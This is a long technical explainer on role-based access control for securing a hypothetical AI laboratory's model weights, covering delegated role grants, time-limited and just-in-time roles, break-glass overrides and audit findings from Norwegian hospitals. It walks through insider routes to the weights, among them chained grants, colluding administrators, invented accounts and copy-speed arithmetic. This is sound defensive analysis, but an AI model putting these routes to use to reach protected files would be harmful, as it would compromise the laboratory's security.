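Suppose training runs keep crashing at night, and the laboratory wants Trainers to get help quickly. It gives Jun a new administrative role, Run Coordinator. It also hires an eleventh person, Kim, as a Researcher. Two can_assign rules are in force:

| Who may grant | Condition | Role granted |
|---|---|---|
| Access Administrator (Hana) | The person is a Researcher | Trainer |
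| Run Coordinator (Jun) | The person is a Trainer | Cluster Engineer |

Kim, a Researcher, can get read access through two grants, although checking either rule alone would not reveal this. Hana's rule does not cover reading weights, and Jun's rule does not apply to people who are only Researchers. But Hana can make Kim a Trainer in March, and Jun can then make Kim a Cluster Engineer in April. If Kim later stops being a Trainer, the Cluster Engineer role remains, because ARBAC97 tests a condition only when the administrator makes the grant.

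Jun can take the same route. If Hana makes him a Trainer while Ben is on leave, which is reasonable, the second rule does not prevent Jun from making himself a Cluster Engineer.

Reachability analysis determines whether a person could gain a given role through any sequence of grants and removals that the rules allow. In this example, Eli and Fay already hold Cluster Engineer. Ana and Ben are one grant away. Jun and Kim are two grants away, as are Chen and Dara, who qualify because Evaluators are also Researchers. Eight of the eleven people are therefore possible readers, although AuthorizedUsers returns only two names.

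A third rule might let Hana make anyone a Researcher, since querying the model is among the least dangerous permissions. Hana and Ivo would then be three grants away from the weights. Gus could not become a Trainer while he was the Releaser, because a static constraint bars anyone from holding both roles, but he could if someone first removed him from Releaser. All eleven people could then reach the weights.

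The laboratory could repair the second rule by adding a condition that candidates cannot meet through the first and third rules. For example, it could create a Weights-Cleared role that only a third administrator may grant, and require Jun's candidates to hold both that role and Trainer. Kim could still become a Cluster Engineer, but only after the third administrator had decided that Kim should be able to read the weights.

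### What is proved about such questions

Delegating administration lets a large system grow, but it can also weaken an organisation's control over its resources. Li and Tripunitara's *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control* proposes an analysis that checks whether the properties the organisation cares about will hold whatever its delegated administrators do.

*Policy analysis for Administrative Role-Based Access Control* (2011) covers several such properties besides reachability. Availability means that a group of administrators cannot remove a person from a role, which the laboratory would want for Ivo as Auditor. Containment means that every member of one role also belongs to another, such as every Cluster Engineer also being Weights-Cleared.

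Computer scientists had studied a broader version of the problem since the 1970s. *Practical Safety in Flexible Access Control Models* (Jaeger and Tidswell, 2001) calls an access control system safe if no permission can leak to an unauthorised person. A 1976 proof shows that no program can correctly decide whether a system is safe for every configuration of a general model in which commands can create new people and files without limit. According to Crampton and Loizou, two separate proofs established the same result for the 1996 RBAC models, which include administrative permissions.

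Rules like the laboratory's are easier to analyse because the roles, people and rules are fixed, so there are finitely many ways to assign the roles and a program could in principle try them all. But the 2011 paper and *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, by Jha, Li and colleagues, both found that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a method that is always fast. Jha and colleagues also found that several restricted versions of the problem were just as hard.

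The problem seems harder than checking whether static constraints guarantee a policy. A policy violation can be confirmed quickly once found, but even the shortest sequence of grants that leads to a role may be impractically long. The 2011 paper connects the problem to planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. Each can_assign rule is an action with a condition and an effect.

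### What a program can check in practice

The hard cases arise when a rule requires that a person not hold a certain role. Without such conditions or static constraints, holding an extra role never blocks a later grant, so a program can apply every rule repeatedly until nothing changes. With eleven people and seven roles, that takes at most 77 grants. A laboratory with 2,000 people and 80 roles would need at most 160,000, which a computer can process in seconds.

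Gus's case is harder because the program must check whether removing one role makes it possible to add another. With seven roles, each person can hold any of 128 combinations, which is easy to search, but 80 roles have about 10²⁴ combinations. The program can search fewer by working backwards from the role that matters, Cluster Engineer. Only Trainer leads to Cluster Engineer, only Researcher leads to Trainer, and only Releaser blocks this path. Those four roles have 16 combinations. If 12 of a larger laboratory's 80 roles mattered, there would be 4,096.

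The program can search person by person only if the administrative roles stay fixed. If Hana can appoint administrators, Kim's route to the weights might begin with a change to someone else's roles, so the program has to consider everyone together. ARBAC97 avoids this by leaving control of administrative roles to the chief security officer.

The result is also a worst case, because it assumes that every administrator makes whichever grant would help. Kim's route needs both Hana and Jun, so it is less of a concern than a route Hana could complete alone. A useful report would list the smallest group of administrators that each route needs. Jha, Li and colleagues (2005) studied the threat from administrators alongside the reachability problem in *Security Analysis and Administrative Insider Threat Assessment in Role-Based Access Control*.

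### Limiting the grantor

The simplest control is to forbid administrators from assigning roles to themselves. The system compares the name of the person issuing AssignUser with the name in the command and refuses if they match. An administrator can get around this by assigning the role to an invented employee, or by giving her own role permission to read the files. Two administrators can also assign the role to each other. A stronger version would refuse any command that adds to the permissions of the person who issues it. This would stop administrators from adding permissions to their own roles, but they could still invent an employee or assign roles to each other.

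The laboratory can also prevent anyone from both granting and using access by placing a static constraint on the Access Administrator and Cluster Engineer roles. Hana then cannot hold both roles, even if a colleague tries to give her the second. As with Ana's on-call role, though, the constraint applies to roles and not permissions, so it would not prevent someone from adding a read permission to Access Administrator. It also gives no protection if Hana can delete it.

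The laboratory should therefore divide the commands between two people, as ARBAC97 suggests. Hana would decide who belongs to each role, and someone else, such as a storage engineer, would control the permissions, the hierarchy and the constraints. Hana could then no longer add the read permission to her own role or delete the constraint, and the engineer could not assign themselves the Cluster Engineer role.

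This division is weaker than it appears, because each of them can use what the other has already set up. The Cluster Engineer role already has the read permission, so Hana only has to add an accomplice to it. If the storage engineer holds the Researcher role, he only has to give that role the read permission, though several colleagues would also receive it. A laboratory should therefore bar the person who controls permissions from holding any role they can edit, or require a second person to approve the change.

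A second approval helps with all of these cases. When Hana tries to add someone to Cluster Engineer, the system holds the command until another person agrees, and records both names in a log that neither can edit. One common failure is that Hana may control who the approvers are. If she can grant Read Approver or a similar role, she can appoint a friend, so she must not be able to grant the approvers' role.

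The second problem is that approvers stop checking requests carefully. An approver who sees forty routine requests a week will probably approve "add Kim to Trainer" without thinking about Jun's rule. The system could run the reachability check before each request and show the result, such as "this change leaves Kim one grant away from reading the weights". It could also send a request to a second person only if it would add someone to the list of possible readers, so that the second person has few to review.

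Independent review comes last because it finds misuse only after the event. If Ivo compares the list of Cluster Engineers with the approved names every Monday, Hana can add an account on Tuesday, copy the two-terabyte checkpoint in four and a half hours and remove the account by evening. Ivo should instead review the log of changes to the list and get an alert whenever someone new becomes able to read the checkpoint. Hana should also be unable to remove him from the Auditor role, since she could otherwise do so before adding the account.

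### Who controls the identity system

All these controls depend on another system to identify who is logged in. In most organisations this is an identity provider, a service that holds everyone's accounts, checks their passwords and security keys, and confirms their identity to other systems. Anyone who can take over Hana's account can do whatever Hana can do. At a typical company, that includes the provider's administrators and possibly a help desk employee who can reset her password and register a new security key. A database administrator might not need her account, because writing the pair (Kim, Cluster Engineer) directly into the table of assignments would bypass AssignUser and its checks.

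Microsoft suffered an attack of this kind in late 2023. According to the company's January 2024 account, a Russian state-sponsored group guessed the password of an old test account that lacked a second login step. The attackers then gained control of an old test application that still had extensive access to the company's main systems. They created more applications and used the old one to grant the new ones a role that allowed access to employees' mailboxes. They read the email of some senior leaders and of security and legal staff for weeks before Microsoft noticed.

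The attackers wanted email, not model weights, but their route resembles Kim's. They used a test account to reach an application that could grant roles, and one of those roles gave access to the mailboxes. A review of who could read executives' email would probably not have listed the test account. A laboratory that searches for routes to its weights should therefore include software accounts that can grant roles, accounts in test systems and anyone who can reset an administrator's login.

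Adding administrators to supervise the administrators leaves open who supervises the new ones. Sandhu and colleagues stopped at one level and left the administrative roles to a chief security officer, who may also change the hierarchy at will. For a laboratory, that concentrates the risk in one person and one password. The laboratory could instead require two people who hold physical keys and report to different managers for any change to the identity provider's settings or administrators.

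As a separate check, the storage system can keep its own short list of people who may read the weights, and the identity provider would have no ability to edit that list. To open a file, a person would need both the Cluster Engineer role and a place on the list. An attacker who controlled the identity provider could give Kim the role but could not add Kim to the list. The attacker could still impersonate Eli or Fay, who are already on the list, unless the storage system also checked a physical key that it had registered itself. The list would also offer no protection if the same engineer administered both systems.

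## Roles limited by time and circumstance

Eli and Fay can open the weight files at any hour, although each may need to do so only once a week. They can leave the Cluster Engineer role inactive in a session, but a thief with Eli's password could activate it at three in the morning. No command in the 2004 standard takes a time as input, so a product that offers only the standard's functions cannot restrict a role to working hours or end an activation after two hours.

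*An Access Control Model Supporting Periodicity Constraints and Temporal Reasoning* (Bertino, Bettini and colleagues, 1998) describes permissions that the system grants automatically during set intervals and revokes when the intervals end. In 2001, two members of that group applied the same idea to roles.

### Roles on a timetable

In *TRBAC* (Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, 2001), every role is either enabled or disabled at a given time, and the people who hold a role may activate it only while it is enabled. One of the paper's examples is a role for part-time staff who work only from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m.

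A schedule can operate the switch through a periodic event, written (I, P, p:E). I is the overall period in which the rule applies, P is a recurring time, p is a priority and E enables or disables a role. The laboratory could write two, where H means high priority:

([1/1/2027, ∞], Weekdays-9, H:enable Cluster Engineer)

([1/1/2027, ∞], Weekdays-17, H:disable Cluster Engineer)

In words, from 1 January 2027 the role switches on at nine every weekday and off at five. Weekdays-9 is short for this expression:

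all·Weeks + {1, …, 5}·Days + 10·Hours ▷ 1·Hours

The expression selects the tenth hour of the first five days of every week, and the part after the triangle sets the length to one hour. The laboratory needs both rules because an enabled role stays enabled until something disables it. The length matters because, under the formal definition, a periodic event repeats at every hour of its interval. If the first rule covered nine to five and a security officer disabled the role at eleven because of a suspected theft, the rule would enable it again at twelve.

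A role trigger makes one role's switch depend on another's:

enable Cluster Engineer → H:enable Read Approver

A trigger switches on the role that approves readings whenever the Cluster Engineer role switches on. In a hospital example from Bertino and colleagues, the night nurse's role switches on with the night doctor's. A trigger can also include a delay. The role for trainee nurses switches on two hours after the day nurse's, because the day nurses are too busy at first to supervise trainees.

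The security officer can also change a role directly, and these requests override schedules and triggers by default. A request can apply to one person. For example, the officer can stop a trainee nurse named Mary from activating her role after she does something dangerous. Similarly, the request "disable Cluster Engineer for Fay" excludes only Fay from a role that Fay holds, which Core RBAC gave Hana no way to do.

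If two rules conflict, the one with the higher priority wins, and in a tie disabling beats enabling. Priorities do not resolve every conflict, however. Suppose Hana wants Trainer and Cluster Engineer never to be enabled together, and writes two triggers of equal priority:

enable Trainer → disable Cluster Engineer

enable Cluster Engineer → disable Trainer

If both roles are due to switch on at nine, either trigger can fire and cancel the other, so two different outcomes fit the rules. Bertino and colleagues devised a test that finds such problems in advance. It builds a graph of which events can cause or block others, and rejects the rules if any loop in the graph contains a blocking link. Rules that pass have exactly one outcome for any series of requests. They call such rules "safe", meaning unambiguous, though safe rules may still leak permissions. The test is quick, but it also rejects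 some rules that would never cause trouble.

### Limits on how long and how often

TRBAC controls when Eli may activate a role but not how long he keeps it. Joshi, Bertino and colleagues (2005), in *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* (GTRBAC), therefore separated three role states. Nobody can use a disabled role. Members may activate an enabled role, and the role is active once at least one person has done so. If an active role becomes disabled, its users lose its permissions mid-session. When Hana removes a role that Fay is using, the 2004 standard lets the vendor decide whether Fay loses its permissions mid-session.

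GTRBAC applies time limits to role assignments and activations as well as to turning roles on and off. Each rule below is a separate example, and dates give the month first.

| Kind of rule | Notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic assignment | ([6/1/2027, 6/14/2027], all·Days, H:assignU Cluster Engineer to Ben) | Ben holds the role for two weeks while Fay is away |
| Duration of enabling | (2 hours, H:enable Cluster Engineer) | Whenever something enables the role, it stays enabled for two hours |
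| Total active time | ([1/1/2027, ∞], all·Weeks, 4 hours, [2 hours], activeR_total Cluster Engineer) | All activations in a week add up to at most four hours, and one person's to at most two |
| Time per activation | (2 hours, activeR_max Cluster Engineer) | Each activation ends after two hours |
| Number of activations | ([1/1/2027, ∞], all·Weeks, 2, activeR_n Cluster Engineer) | People may activate the role at most twice a week |
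| Activations at once | (1, activeR_con Cluster Engineer) | Only one activation may be open at a time |

GTRBAC keeps TRBAC's triggers, but they cannot activate a role for someone, because activation is the person's own decision. A trigger can still deactivate a role.

Time limits can fail if roles inherit from each other. Suppose the debugging link that made Trainer senior to Cluster Engineer is still in place, and Trainer stays enabled all night because training runs continue overnight. In what Joshi and colleagues call a weakly restricted hierarchy, a senior role inherits permissions even while the junior role is disabled. Ana and Ben could then read the weights at midnight, when Eli and Fay could not. The laboratory would need a strongly restricted hierarchy, in which inheritance requires both roles to be enabled.

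Joshi and colleagues also defined three time-based versions of static separation of duty. Suppose the laboratory applies one to Trainer and Evaluator, with the four quarters of 2027 as its intervals:

- The weak form stops Ana from holding both roles at the same moment.
- The strong form stops her from holding both in the same quarter, even one after the other.
- The extended strong form stops her from holding both at any time in the four quarters.

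The strong form partly solves the problem of the buyer who changes jobs and pays for his own order. But Ana could still train a checkpoint on 30 June and sign its report on 1 July. The extended form prevents this until the end of the year, but it also bars her from evaluating models she has never touched. A history check on each checkpoint is more precise.

### Place, device and an open ticket

A laboratory may also want to know where Eli is, what computer he is using and why he needs the files. TRBAC and GTRBAC do not have such conditions, but the laboratory could add them to its own check. For person u, checkpoint c and time t, it might require:

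enabled(Cluster Engineer, t) ∧ room(u, t) = secure ∧ managed(device(u, t)) ∧ open_ticket(u, c, t)

Eli could then read a checkpoint only while the role is enabled, and only from the secure room, on a company-managed computer, with an open fault ticket that names him and the checkpoint.

These conditions depend on the systems that supply the facts. Entra Privileged Identity Management, which controls sensitive roles in Microsoft's cloud, lets an administrator require people to enter a ticket number when they activate a role. According to Microsoft's *ticketInfo resource type*, the ticket consists of two pieces of text, a number and a description of the ticketing system. Microsoft describes the number as an information-only field that the service does not check against any ticketing system, so Eli could type any number. The laboratory would need its own software to confirm that the ticket exists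 and is still open, and that somebody other than Eli opened it.

The device condition is stronger. Administrators can require people who may use certain roles to work only on devices that comply with company rules, so a stolen password alone is not enough. A thief who controls Eli's laptop would still pass the check.

If the system checks the ticket only at activation, Eli keeps his access for two hours even if a colleague closes the ticket after ten minutes. To avoid this, the laboratory could use TRBAC's triggers. The ticketing system would enable an empty role called Incident when a ticket opens and disable it when the last open ticket closes. Two triggers would then enable and disable Cluster Engineer along with Incident. However, anyone who could open a ticket could then enable a role that grants read access to the weights.

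### Eligible instead of permanent

Current products reach much the same result as GTRBAC's limits on activation by a simpler route, just-in-time access. Microsoft distinguishes an active assignment, which a person can use without doing anything further, from an eligible one, which they must activate first. In the laboratory, access to the files would work like this:

1. Hana makes Eli eligible for Cluster Engineer, with a start and an end date.
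2. When a run fails, Eli asks to activate the role. He chooses a length of time up to a maximum that an administrator has set, and gives a reason.
3. Eli proves his identity with a second login step.
4. Gus, the approver, receives an email and accepts or refuses.
5. Eli repairs the fault. When the time runs out he loses access, and he has to activate the role again if he needs more.

Eli can ask to extend his eligibility shortly before the end date or renew it afterwards, and an administrator has to approve either request.

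The approval and the identity check are the main additions to GTRBAC, in which a member may activate an enabled role whenever the limits allow. Many systems also use short-lived credentials, which are digital passes that a program presents with each request. They expire within minutes or hours, so a thief who copies one cannot use it for long. A credential's expiry has to match that of the role activation. If Eli's activation ends at 2 p.m. but he obtained a one-hour credential at 1:59, he could keep reading until 2:59 unless the storage system checks his role at every read.

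The newer practice has lost most of the formal rules. Microsoft's overview describes start and end dates and a maximum length for each activation, but no weekly limit, no triggers between roles and no test for ambiguous rules. Eli could therefore activate the role for two hours repeatedly, as long as Gus kept approving. A product with so few kinds of rule has less need for an ambiguity test, but conflicts still occur. If Hana makes Eli eligible and forgets to delete his old permanent assignment, he keeps standing access, because permissions from different assignments add up. Under TRBAC, disabling a role takes precedence over enabling it, so one command would shut off the role however Eli had received it.

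Security guides advise against permanent access to powerful roles. A configuration rule for Entra on STIG Viewer (2025), a site that lists US Defense Department security settings, counts every privileged role whose end time is set to permanent as a "finding", or fault to correct. Tenable's *5.3.1 (L2) Ensure 'Privileged Identity Management' is used to manage roles* reproduces similar advice from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, to remove permanent members from privileged roles and make them eligible for those roles instead. Neither guide gives figures for how much theft this prevents.

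An eligible person can, by activating the role, reach everything that a permanent member can, so a list of possible readers must include both. The laboratory also has to check what each activation gives access to. Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* explains that the ordinary access page can make someone eligible for a group of resources but not for a single resource. If the weight store shares a group with other systems, Eli's activation could give him access to those as well.

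### What shorter hours achieve

With standing access, Eli and Fay expose the weights for 2 × 168 = 336 person-hours a week. If each instead activates the role once a week for two hours, the exposure falls to 4 person-hours, or about 1.2 per cent of that. These figures, like the others for the laboratory, are illustrative.

The reduction helps most against brief intrusions. Suppose Eli activates the role for the same two hours every week, and malicious code reaches his laptop at a random time and stays for L hours. The code can read the weights if its stay overlaps with those two hours. For stays of up to 166 hours, the probability of an overlap is (L + 2)/168, which is 1.2 per cent for code that lasts only a moment and 15 per cent for code that lasts a day. Code that stays for a week is certain to overlap.

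Time limits do even less to stop copying once someone has access. A link of 10 gigabits per second carries one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At that rate, the laboratory's two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes, so a thief could copy it four times in one two-hour activation.

The laboratory therefore has to limit speed as well as time. At 10 megabits per second, a two-hour activation lets out at most 9 GB. Copying out the 500 GB four-bit version of the model would take 56 activations, or 28 weeks at two a week. This limit would also stop Eli from moving a checkpoint to another cluster himself, so such transfers would have to go through a separate service with its own approval.

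Activation also makes the logs more useful. With standing access, Ivo cannot easily tell whether a read at 3 a.m. on a Sunday was a theft or an urgent repair. If every read must fall within an approved activation, he can compare the reads with the week's two activation requests and investigate any that match neither.

### When a role expires during a training run

Short role activations suit repairs but not training, because a 60-day run that saves a checkpoint every four hours needs write access throughout. If Ana's job writes under her own account and her Trainer role expires on day 20, whether it can keep saving checkpoints depends on how the product handles expiry.

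If the product ends her access at once, as GTRBAC does when an activation's time runs out, the job cannot save its next checkpoint. If the role expired at 6 p.m. on Friday, just after a save, and a machine failed at 10 a.m. on Monday, the laboratory would lose 64 hours of training instead of at most four. If the storage system checks her role only when the job first connects, the run continues, but the job also keeps its write access after the role expires.

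Ana could keep renewing the role instead. With an eight-hour maximum, she would need 180 activations in 60 days, some of them in the middle of the night. Gus would soon approve them without reading the reasons.

For this reason, laboratories have to run long jobs under service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. The example laboratory's job service already has one, so a run that Ana has started no longer depends on her role, even if it restarts after a crash. If the laboratory dismisses Ana for misconduct, however, someone should review the run before it continues.

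A service account cannot use just-in-time access in the same way. Microsoft does not allow eligible assignments for applications and other software identities because they cannot perform the activation steps. The account therefore always has access, which adds 168 hours a week to the 4 that Eli and Fay need and brings the total to 172, or 51 per cent of the original 336 instead of 1.2 per cent. The service account's hours are less dangerous in some ways, since it does not open email attachments and should run only reviewed code. But nobody approves its individual reads, and because it works through the night, an alarm for unusual hours would not catch a thief who used it.

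The laboratory can narrow this access by giving each run its own account. That account should be able to add checkpoints to the run's folder and read them back, but not overwrite them or open any other model. It should work only from the training cluster, with credentials that the cluster renews every hour.

The account also needs an end date, which Microsoft allows for active assignments. Faults often delay runs, so a date that is too early would stop the job from saving, and one that is too late would leave the access in place after the work is done. A TRBAC trigger can tie the expiry to the run itself:

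disable Run 7 → H:disable Run 7 Writer after 24

In this example, Run 7 is a role with no permissions, and Ana or Ben disables it when the run is complete. The writing role switches off 24 hours later, which leaves time to save the final checkpoint. A fixed expiry date a few weeks after the run's planned end would cover a run that nobody had marked as complete, and the system should warn the run's owner a week before that date.

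Every account also needs an owner who is still at the laboratory. If Ana leaves during the run, Ben should take over the account and replace any credentials she could have seen. Otherwise the account may stay active after the run with its permissions intact, like the forgotten test application that the attackers used at Microsoft.

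## Emergency access that overrides the rules

Just-in-time access works only if an approver answers, and a timetable works only if faults happen during working hours. Suppose the example laboratory's released model starts giving customers dangerous instructions at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Dara is on call and notices, but only Gus can change which version customers use, and he is asleep. Every rule the laboratory has added against theft and tampering makes such a delay more likely. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, compare too little access to a denial of service because it stops people from doing their jobs.

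The usual remedy is break-glass access, which lets someone override a refusal in an emergency. The system records what they did, and other people review it. The name comes from fire alarms that people set off by breaking a glass cover.

### The steps of an override

If the laboratory gives its on-call staff an override for withdrawing a released model, Dara's Sunday would go like this:

1. **Declaration.** Dara tries to withdraw the model and the system refuses. It offers an override, and Dara picks the type of emergency and gives a reason.
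2. **Stronger authentication.** Dara has to touch a physical security key, even though the session is already open.
3. **Limited permissions.** The session gains permission to withdraw the released model and nothing else.
4. **Alert.** The system immediately calls Gus and Ivo, the Auditor.
5. **Expiry.** The permission ends after an hour.
6. **Review.** On Monday, someone who took no part compares the log with Dara's reason and decides whether the override was justified.

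Under just-in-time access, Gus would have to approve the request before Dara could act. With emergency access, he learns of it while Dara is acting, so the later steps have to make up for the missing approval.

Many organisations use a cruder version based on special accounts. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, describe four stages: create powerful accounts in advance, distribute their details (for example on a printed page or smart card), monitor their use, and clean up afterwards. They object that these accounts can be lost or stolen, and that keeping emergency rights outside the normal policy makes it hard to work out in advance who can do what.

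### When a refusal becomes a conditional yes

Dean Povey gave emergency access a theoretical basis in the late 1990s. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes an "optimistic" access control system, which is designed on the assumption that people have good reasons for what they do and relies on auditing and recovery when they don't.

If Ana overwrites a checkpoint under an override, the storage system can restore the old version, provided it kept one, but nothing can undo Eli copying the weights. Optimistic control therefore suits actions that the laboratory can reverse, which excludes reading the weight files.

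Brucker and Petritsch built the override into the policy itself. They treat a policy as a rule that allows or denies each request, and write p ⊑ p′ if policy p′ allows everything that p allows. The normal policy is p_reg. An emergency level is any more permissive policy:

L = {p | p_reg ⊑ p, p ≠ p_reg}

At any time, a level is either active or inactive, and a separate policy determines who may switch it on. The system handles a request r as follows:

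- If p_reg allows r, the system grants it as usual.
- If p_reg denies r but an active level allows it, the system grants r together with that level's obligations.
- If no active policy allows r, the system refuses.

An obligation is something that must happen whenever the level grants access, such as detailed logging, a message to an administrator or a confirmation from the user. When the system asks for confirmation, Brucker and Petritsch want it to explain which permission the user lacks, why, and what could go wrong.

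If several levels would allow a request, the system uses the one closest to the normal policy. Suppose the laboratory has a Fault level, which allows staff to withdraw a model, and a Crisis level, which also allows them to close the whole service but requires a second person to confirm. If Dara withdraws a model while both levels are active, only the Fault level's obligations apply. When two levels are equally close to the normal policy, the result depends on the vendor's implementation, so a laboratory should arrange its levels in a single order.

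Brucker and Petritsch require the system to refuse a request if it cannot fulfil an obligation. That is right for reading weights, since nobody should open the files while the log is down. The same rule would be dangerous for emergency stops, because a thief could block them by disabling the log server. For stops, the laboratory should accept a weaker obligation, such as a local record that the system forwards later.

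The model also has a mirror image, in which an emergency takes permissions away:

L_deny = {p | p ⊑ p_reg, p ≠ p_reg}

The system then grants a request only if the normal policy allows it and no active emergency policy denies it. This suits a suspected theft, when the laboratory wants to stop even Eli and Fay from reading the files. Brucker and Petritsch present the two kinds of level separately, so a laboratory that uses both has to decide which takes precedence. Denial should take precedence, because otherwise a thief could get around the lockdown by declaring a different emergency.

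### What happens to separation of duty

An override can defeat separation of duty without breaking any static or dynamic constraint, because both kinds of constraint limit how many conflicting roles a user can have, and Brucker and Petritsch's override adds individual permissions instead of roles.

Suppose an emergency level lets Chen promote a checkpoint when Gus is unreachable. Chen still holds only the Evaluator role and has only that role active, so both formulas remain true. But Chen can now both sign the evaluation report and promote the checkpoint, so Ana and Chen could complete a release by themselves, although the laboratory's policy requires three people.

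The static constraint rules out an Emergency role senior to Trainer, Evaluator and Releaser, as it ruled out Research Lead. An administrator who runs into this will probably give the Emergency role those three roles' permissions directly. The standard allows that, as it did when Hana let the On-call role sign reports, and anyone holding the Emergency role can then release a model alone.

The laboratory should therefore check its separation-of-duty policies against every permission each person could have, including those gained through an override. Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck, in *Generic Support for RBAC Break-Glass Policies in Process-Aware Information Systems*, propose a break-glass extension of RBAC that checks for consistency both when an organisation designs its rules and while the system is running. A design-stage check would expose Chen's extra permission before any emergency.

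Some commercial products let administrators build exceptions into the constraint itself. Novell's identity management software, as described in its manual *Managing Separation of Duties Constraints*, lets an administrator choose whether an exception needs approval. If approval isn't required, the system approves every request. Even when it is required, the system skips it for someone who gets a conflicting role indirectly, for example by joining a group, and only logs the exception. In such a product, Hana could give Ana the Evaluator role without anyone's approval by adding her to the right group. A buyer should test this with a dummy account.

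The history check can stay in force during an emergency. If Ana produces a checkpoint then, the job service still records her as its writer, so she cannot sign its report. Returning to an older version does not require breaking separation of duty either, because a Trainer, an Evaluator and the Releaser have already done their parts for that version. The laboratory can create a permission that only allows restoring the previous release, which Dara could use without being able to promote anything new.

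### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals have long used overrides because a doctor may need the record of an unexpected patient. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, argues that access to information takes precedence over privacy in a crisis, so clinicians must be able to bypass access controls.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions to its access rules. They concluded that staff used these too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

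In March 2006, hospitals in Central Norway logged more than 295,000 uses of "actualisation", which lets staff get access that the normal rules refuse if they give a reason. About 43 per cent of the 12,258 users did this at least once, an average of 56 times each, and they opened about 54 per cent of 99,352 patients' records this way. If a reviewer spent one minute on each use, reviewing that month's log would take about 4,900 hours, or a month's full-time work for some 30 people.

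Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, examined the same practice eight years later in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. In April and May 2014, auditors watched staff use the record systems in sixteen departments at four large hospital trusts. They also interviewed staff, checked selected patient records and compared the results with each trust's written procedures.

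All four systems prompted users for a reason before granting exceptional access, but accepted any word or character. The preset reasons in the menus often did not match the work staff were doing. As a result, the auditors found it hard to tell whether people had needed the access.

The trusts reviewed very little of it.

| Trust | What it reviewed |
|---|---|
| Oslo | Prominent patients' logs twice a year, and cases where a patient suspected misuse, out of more than 100 million lookups a year |
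| Trondheim (St. Olavs) | About ten log checks a year |
| Northern Norway | 45 log checks in three years |
| Bergen | The emergency-access log every month, and other logs sporadically |

Bergen differed partly in scale. It had a separate emergency right to access any patient's record and normally gave that right only to doctors, and a log of its use is short enough to read. In northern Norway, nurses, secretaries and care assistants had the emergency right too.

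The auditors found another fault in northern Norway. When one person there used actualisation on a patient's record, the system also opened the record to other staff for 24 hours. A laboratory product would have the same fault if it attached an override to the checkpoint instead of the person, and Eli's repair would then let others read the weights.

These figures show how often staff went around the rules and how seldom anyone checked. They do not measure theft or snooping, and all of them come from one country. A laboratory also has far fewer people and objects to manage than a hospital. But overuse could easily happen there for the same reason. If the normal rules do not fit the work, people will use the override to do it, and reviewers will stop reading the log. When staff override the same refusal every week, the laboratory should change the rule.

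### Emergencies in a laboratory

A doctor in an emergency needs to read a patient's records, but the first response to an emergency in an AI laboratory is usually to stop, isolate or restore something, none of which requires opening the weight files.

| Emergency | First response | Permission | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run is failing | Pause it, or restart it from an earlier checkpoint through the job service | (pause, run), (restart, run) | Trainers, Cluster Engineers and everyone on call |
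| A released model is causing harm | Take it offline or return to the previous release | (withdraw, model), (restore, previous release) | Everyone on call |
| Someone may be copying the weights | Block all reads and outgoing traffic, and suspend the account | (isolate, weight files), (suspend, account) | Everyone on call, but only two people together may reopen the store |
| The administrators are locked out | Register a new login for one administrator | (reset, administrator login) | Two people together, using sealed keys |

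Many people should have the power to stop things, because mistaken stops do little harm. If 30 people in a larger laboratory can pause a training run, and each does so wrongly once every two years, there will be 15 false stops a year. If the run saves a checkpoint every four hours, the laboratory loses at most 60 hours of training a year, plus the time to restart. Withdrawing a released model is more disruptive because customers may depend on it, but the laboratory can restore it within minutes.

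These permissions still need limits. An intruder could isolate the weight store to keep the security team from monitoring it, so isolation must leave the logs running. The restore permission should cover only the most recent release that the laboratory still considers safe, or someone could bring back an old model with a known flaw.

By contrast, anyone who can override a denied request to read the weights is a possible reader, even if they never use the override. If the same 30 people had that right, the earlier illustrative risk of 1 per cent per person per year would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one theft a year, against 2 per cent for two readers. AuthorizedUsers would not list these people, because they hold no role with the read permission, so a laboratory with such an override must add them to its list of readers by hand.

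The laboratory should leave reading checkpoint files out of the emergency override and use just-in-time access instead, with an approver available at all hours. The strongest argument for letting the override include reading is that a run may crash and nobody can diagnose it without opening the files. At an illustrative $2 an hour for each of 10,000 chips, leaving the cluster idle for ten hours while waiting for an approver costs $200,000. But the laboratory can avoid most of that cost by paying several approvers to take turns on call, and a second person still has to approve access.

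### Sealed accounts

Administrator lockout is the hardest case because the system that would check an override has itself failed. The laboratory needs an account that works without the identity provider, and the traditional method is to seal its password or security key in an envelope or a safe.

Official advice exempts such accounts from the usual rule against permanent access. Microsoft advises customers of its identity service to keep at least two emergency accounts with the highest administrator role permanently assigned. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, calls for systems to disable emergency accounts automatically after a set period, but exempts accounts of last resort, such as a local login for use when the network is down.

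A permanent account that bypasses the normal login is also a good target for a thief. The laboratory can reduce the risk by requiring two keys, kept in separate safes by people who report to different managers. It should also limit the account to restoring one administrator's login. That administrator could still grant roles, so the account must not be able to change the storage system's separate list of permitted readers.

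Sealed accounts also fail because nobody has tested them. The key may have expired, or the person who knew the safe's combination may have left. The laboratory should test each account every few months and whenever a key holder leaves. The test should set off the same alert as a real emergency, so that it checks the alert as well as the account.

The log of a shared account doesn't show which person used it. The Norwegian auditors found the same problem with ordinary accounts. Staff in three of the four Oslo departments they tested had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, which puts the wrong name in the log. Each key to the sealed account should therefore belong to a named person, and the safe should have its own record of who opened it.

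### Alerts, logs and the time a review may take

The alert should go to at least two people who do not report to the person using the override or to each other, through a channel that the override cannot disable. An email is enough for a paused training run. For anything that could expose the weights, someone must be awake to receive the alert, because a thief on a fast link could copy them in less than half an hour.

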